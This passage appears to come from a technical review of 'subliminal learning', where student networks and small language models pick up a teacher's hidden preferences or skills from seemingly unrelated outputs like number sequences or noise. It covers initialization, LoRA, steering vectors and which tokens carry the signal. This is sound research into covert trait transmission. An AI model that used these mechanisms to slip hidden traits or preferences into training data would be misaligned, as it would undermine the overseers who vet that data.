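Li and colleagues concluded instead that shared initialization is a strict prerequisite, because their student scored 9.52% when the teacher started from different random values. But changing the teacher's starting values changes its heads as well as its hidden layers. A mismatched class head is enough to produce that score by itself, so the experiment can't show whether the hidden layers needed to match. The derivation doesn't answer the question either, since a different start removes the guarantee of transfer but doesn't rule transfer out.

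The same problem affects Madl's test of teachers whose starting parameters differed from their students'. Those students also scored at chance. Chauhan and Shah moved the teacher's starting parameters away from the student's by adding increasing amounts of random noise, and accuracy fell smoothly to chance. Their noise also affected both the heads and the hidden layers. All of these results fit Brockers and colleagues' account, in which the class head must match and the student also needs either the teacher's auxiliary head or similar hidden layers at the start, and learns best with both.

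### Failure from an identical start

The student uses the class head it started with, while the teacher's class head changes during training. Transfer works only if the two heads are still roughly aligned at the end. Brockers and colleagues explain why they usually are. The class head has one row of weights per digit, and in a wide layer these random rows are nearly perpendicular to one another. Early in training, the hidden values for each digit shift in the direction of that digit's row. Later corrections to the row point mostly along its existing direction, so it grows longer but hardly turns.

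The transfer breaks down when the last hidden layer is very wide. Brockers and colleagues gave teacher and student identical starting values and increased the layer's width to about 10,000 units. The teacher remained accurate, but the student's accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. In so many dimensions, random errors in the gradient accumulate and turn the heads away from their starting directions. Most of the damage came from the student's auxiliary head. Freezing that head made the decline much slower, but some decline remained even with both heads frozen.

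A high learning rate for the teacher can also end transfer. Chauhan and Shah trained teachers at different rates and gave each student the same start as its teacher:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

Zhang and Chen found the same rise and fall in a network with six auxiliary logits. A teacher whose weights have barely changed has little to pass on, but if they change too much, the teacher no longer resembles the student's starting point. Chauhan and Shah argue that the teacher still carries the information at the highest rate in the table, because its auxiliary logits distinguish the digits about as well as before. But they measured this on images of digits, and the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs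 for noise.

The theorem assumes a small teacher displacement, so it doesn't rule out these failures. But transfer also works at displacements well beyond those that are obviously small. At the rate of 0.0001, which gave the best students, training changed the teacher's first layer by 41% of its original size.

A shared start is thus a sufficient premise for the one-step theorem, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer after full training. The network with one hidden value shows how a student can succeed without a shared start. Suppose the student has the teacher's two heads, but its hidden weights start at (0.3, −0.4) instead of (0, 0). One step of size 0.05 on the input (1, −1) moves them to (0.18, −0.28). The theorem's guarantee fails for this step, whose inner product with the teacher displacement is −0.012. The student's digit output on (2, 1) falls from 0.2 to 0.08,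 away from the teacher's 0.5. But if the student keeps training on varied static, it ends up with exactly the teacher's digit output, because only the teacher's hidden weights, (0.2, 0.1), reproduce the teacher's auxiliary output everywhere.

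## From one step to full training and to language models

The theorem covers one small training step by a student whose teacher's weights have changed only slightly from the initialization the two networks share. But the digit-reading student takes about 300 steps. In the best-known language-model experiments, the teacher's weights have not changed, because researchers gave the teacher an instruction instead of training it.

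### After the first step

If a network's Jacobian never changed, the guarantee would extend to the whole of training. Each step would multiply the remaining gap between student and teacher by the same matrix, I − ηF, where I is the identity matrix. After t steps the gap would be (I − ηF)ᵗD, and the next step, Δₜ, would satisfy

D · Δₜ = η Dᵀ F (I − ηF)ᵗ D.

This is never negative as long as η is at most 1/λ, where λ is again the largest factor by which F stretches any vector. The student would stop moving once it had covered the part of D that affects the imitated outputs. The student in the two-parameter example reached that point in one step, at (0.05, −0.05), where its output on (1, −1) equals the teacher's.

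In a real network, the Jacobian changes as the student moves. Applying the same algebra at the student's current position shows that its next step still points towards the teacher when the remaining gap is small. But later steps can have a negative inner product with D and can make the student worse at the teacher's task. Zhang and Chen object that the student's total movement is a sum of steps taken at different points, each with its own Jacobian, and that the theorem restricts only the first step.

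At each later step, Kitkana and Arora computed the gradients of two losses at the student's current parameters. One was the imitation loss on the current batch of static, and the other was the digit loss on 10,000 labeled pictures that neither network had trained on. The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, averaged over 100 runs. Their mean cosine was 0.0075, about four times the typical size for random directions in a space with this many dimensions. The cosine was higher early in training, when the digit loss fell fastest. These results bear on whether imitation keeps improving the student's digit reading, but they don't show whether the student keeps moving along D.

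Such a small cosine can matter because the aligned parts of the steps add up, while the other parts can cancel. If 300 steps of equal length each had a cosine of 0.0075 with one fixed direction and were otherwise random, their sum would have a cosine of about 0.13 with that direction.

To test whether the alignment causes the transfer, Kitkana and Arora subtracted from the imitation gradient its component along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients had a positive inner product. Average accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the imitation loss followed almost the same curve as before. When the cosine between the gradients is 0.0075, the subtraction reduces a step's first-order progress on imitation by less than 0.01%.

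However, the test removes alignment only on steps where imitation would help with digits, and leaves it on steps where imitation hurts. As one would expect, the digit loss rose markedly. Positive alignment does seem necessary for transfer in this network, but removing alignment of both signs would show more clearly whether anything else contributes.

Merely weakening the alignment did not stop the transfer. Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which Atsushi Yanagisawa and colleagues had used to suppress traits in small language models. This method penalizes the student when its outputs move away from their starting values. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data, then gradually decreases. The alignment dropped during that first pass, but the students still reached 49% accuracy.

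### An attempt to prove that alignment persists

Li and colleagues tried to derive this persistence. They write the teacher displacement as the sum of all the teacher's training steps, then split the effect of one student step on the digit logits for a picture x into three parts:

- the effect of the teacher's own steps on x, calculated with the student's current Jacobian
- a correction for the change in the Jacobian between the teacher's step and the student's
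- the effect of the teacher's steps on all other pictures.

The part from the teacher's steps on x contains the product MMᵀ from the one-step argument, which is positive semi-definite whatever the student's parameters are. Li and colleagues describe the rest as zero-mean noise that averages out over many steps while this first part accumulates.

This averaging is an unproven assumption, and it cannot be quite right. Researchers test students on pictures the teacher never trained on. For those pictures the guaranteed part is zero, so whatever the student can do with them must come from the teacher's steps on other pictures. The formula also measures the gap to the teacher as if the student were still at the shared start.

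The measurements are more convincing. When the teacher and student digit classifiers had the same initialization, individual training steps moved the student's digit logits towards the right answers, noisily but persistently. With different initializations, the average effect was close to zero.

### How much the student learns

The sign of the first step does not determine how much of the trait will transfer. Madl's results with a predictor, the cosine between the student's first step and D, suggest that the first step contains a good deal of information about the whole run. Besides finding the rank correlation of 0.95, Madl fixed predictions of accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. These predictions were off by about six percentage points on average.

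The quantity in the theorem, DᵀFD, predicts accuracy much less well than the cosine does. For a teacher displacement of fixed length, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.10. The cosine does better because it ignores the size of the step. How closely the student ended up matching the auxiliary outputs did not predict its accuracy either. In a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the cosine's correlation with transfer was only 0.45, so it may be a near-perfect predictor only in simple networks.

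Zhang and Chen explain the amount of transfer by the length of D and the share of it that the imitated outputs reveal. They calculate the visible part as

D_visible = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + κI)⁻¹JD,

where J now stacks the Jacobians for every imitated output on every training input, and κ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Apart from κ, this is the point where the student would stop if the Jacobian never changed.

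With six auxiliary logits and 102,400 noise images, the student has to match 614,400 numbers, several times as many as it has parameters. These numbers reflect nearly all of the relevant change in the teacher's parameters, so transfer depends mainly on how far the teacher moves from its initialization. Once the teacher has moved so far that the Jacobian at initialization no longer predicts its outputs, many different parameter changes can produce similar outputs, and the student can match them through changes that don't help it read digits. This would explain why transfer falls again at high teacher learning rates.

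In the experiment with swapped trousers and sandals, low visibility was the limiting factor, and a longer teacher displacement did not compensate for it in classical networks.

Later training can even leave a student that first moved towards its teacher with less of the trait than a control. Xu trained pairs of small language models, one on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and the other, the control, on numbers from a neutral teacher. Both then took the same eight further training steps on data from neither teacher. Across 42 such continuations, with the data in random orders, the owl teacher's student finished with a higher score for owls than the control in 29 cases and a lower score in 13.

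### A teacher that has not moved

An instructed teacher's parameters stay at θ₀, so D is zero and the theorem reduces to 0 ≥ 0. The student still has something to learn, because the teacher's outputs reflect an instruction the student never sees.

Blank and colleagues suggest a way to connect this case to the theorem. They propose that an instruction acts roughly like a steering vector v, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next) to change its behavior. They also propose that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself. Adding v at some layer is equivalent to changing the biases there by v, so on this account the instructed teacher behaves approximately like a teacher whose biases have been displaced by v.

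The student usually trains weights rather than those biases, but in the simplest case a similar argument works. Suppose a layer computes h = Wa from its input a, the student trains only W, and the loss is squared error. After one small step, the change in h on a new input a′ has an inner product with v of approximately

η × average of (a · a′) |J_h v|²,

where J_h is the Jacobian of the imitated outputs with respect to h. The squared length cannot be negative. The student therefore shifts towards v on any new text for which the layer's input has a positive inner product with its inputs during training.

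Blank and colleagues tested the account in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They calculated v as the average difference between a model's activations with the trait instruction and with a neutral one. When they removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding v to the teacher's activations in place of the instruction was enough for the students to acquire it. During training, the shift in the students' activations came to resemble v, and undoing that shift afterwards removed more than half of the preference.

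The account also helps explain why only some traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the strength of the preference v could produce in the original model correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the preference students acquired. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, v had no effect and the students acquired no preference.

Li and colleagues found that students can pick up a teacher's preference for cats by training to match its activations on only a few of the model's 3,584 dimensions, chosen at random. Students trained on two to five dimensions named cats in 50–63% of answers, compared with about 6% for one dimension and about 3% without the bias. This result fits the steering-vector account, since a shift along a single vector would show up in most dimensions, but it does not test that account directly.

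A teacher fine-tuned to love cats does have a displacement, so it is closer to the theorem's setting, but it transferred the preference less well than an instructed teacher did. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned such a teacher on 400 questions and answers, and its students named cats 19% of the time after nine passes through the data. Students of an instructed teacher reached about 68%. A single vector again accounted for much of the effect.

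Hadley and Gultepe report results that are hard to reconcile with this account. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on numbers from an instructed teacher. The trait did not transfer reliably, although it did with ordinary fine-tuning on the same numbers. When they created the teacher with a steering vector instead of an instruction, training a vector worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the vector at only one layer, whereas an instruction changes activations at every layer, so one vector may approximate an instruction well in some models and badly in others. The account also does not explain the digit reader, because students stayed at chance when only their biases were trained.

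### Low-rank training and the optimizer

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the correction has rank at most r, and α sets its scale. Blank and colleagues normally used rank 8, for matrices with thousands of rows and columns.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed transfer only when training combined LoRA with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, did not raise the student's preference above the original model's. The digit reader, by contrast, learns from static with full training and with plain gradient descent. LoRA weakens the theorem's guarantee in much the same way as Adam does, because a step in LoRA's matrices A and B changes the weights W by a transformed version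 of the gradient. The theorem would apply directly only if the teacher had trained the same A and B from the same starting values.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. They generated six sets of 10,000 number sequences for each animal and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B students named the teacher's animal.

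| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The best rank differed by animal, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended heavily on context. Students of the wolf teacher who were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a short text naming the model and its maker, named wolves in up to 50% of answers when that prompt was present, but in no more than about 13% without a system prompt. Switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. One would expect something similar from the factor a · a′, since the learned shift should be strongest where the layer's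 inputs resemble those from training.

Blank and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned students of a steered teacher did learn its vector, but more weakly and less consistently than LoRA students. LoRA might therefore amplify an effect that full fine-tuning leaves too small to notice, in which case "artifact" is too strong a word. The theorem allows for such a small effect because it sets no minimum size for the student's movement along D.

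The evidence on optimizers conflicts. Nief and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent worked about as well as a version of Adam in Qwen2.5-7B, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. Blank and colleagues attribute their failures to a small share of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which drown out the weak signal along v in plain updates. Transfer returned when they froze the tenth of the parameters that Adam scales down most and scaled the rest equally. Adam's finer adjustments are therefore not essential, and plain gradient descent might succeed when the outliers are less extreme.

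Results for the same model vary too. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, while some of Hadley and Gultepe's Llama-3.1-8B students named the teacher's favorite animal nearly every time. So a single failure to produce the effect is weak evidence that it can't occur in a model.

### What in the data carries the trait

An instruction to love owls changes only some of the numbers a teacher writes. Simon Schrodi and colleagues use the term "divergence tokens" for the places where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. According to Hadley and Gultepe's summary of the work, a small fraction of tokens provides most of the signal. Nief and colleagues add that leaving these tokens out of the student's loss eliminates the effect. The theorem doesn't specify which tokens provide the signal, but these results fit its proof, since the average correction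 p − q is zero wherever the two networks already agree.

Schrodi's group also found transfer when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, a case the theorem does not cover. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred best this way, though the preference for eagles transferred better with more randomness.

Another proposal is that traits transfer through links between particular tokens. Amir Zur and colleagues argued that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of certain numbers, such as 087, because a model's output layer has too few dimensions to keep all its tokens separate. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persists without such linked tokens, so the links cannot be the whole explanation.

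Traits can transfer under other conditions, however. Madl fine-tuned Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B to favor one token, such as "seven", then trained students on the teacher's full probabilities with that token left out of the loss. The student's probability for the excluded token rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. The trait transferred through tokens with similar output weights, such as "six" and "eight". In one test, also excluding the token's 100 nearest neighbors cut its probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Madl trained all of the students' weights, so this kind of transfer does not need LoRA.

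Madl concludes that such token preferences transfer independently of initialization, because separately trained models learn similar relations between tokens. This is compatible with the theorem but contradicts the broader claim that hidden traits can pass only between models that share an initialization. Still, a raised probability for "six" and "eight" is fairly good evidence about "seven", so this transfer resembles ordinary dark knowledge more than the owl experiment does.

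Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues trace subliminal effects to log-linear correlations in the data. Blank and colleagues describe their method as choosing a subset of a training set so that a student trained on it acquires a bias absent from the original data. In this method, the choice of examples introduces the bias. The theorem concerns a student that imitates a teacher's outputs, so the result falls outside the theorem and does not contradict it.

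Hadley and Gultepe emphasize accidental structure in the weights. Based on their experiment with added noise, they picture the teacher as an almost random mapping from instructions to numbers, in which similar instructions need not produce similar numbers. A student with the same weights has the same mapping, so it can recover the instruction by training on the numbers. This account agrees with the theorem, whose proof holds whether the entries of the Jacobian are meaningful or accidental. It also suggests why a different base model would learn little from the same numbers.

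The choice of prompts also affects how much of a trait transfers. Li and colleagues expected varied, meaningless inputs to transfer more than specialized text, as static does for the digit reader. They had a Qwen2.5-7B instructed to love cats respond to random numbers, gibberish or medical questions, and trained a student on each set of responses. The student trained on responses to random numbers named cats in 91% of its answers, compared with 63% for gibberish, 34% for medical questions and about 3% for an unbiased model. The order matches their prediction, but they measured only the preferences, not the gradients behind them. Medical questions may also transfer less because they restrict what a sensible answer can contain, which leaves the instruction fewer words to change.
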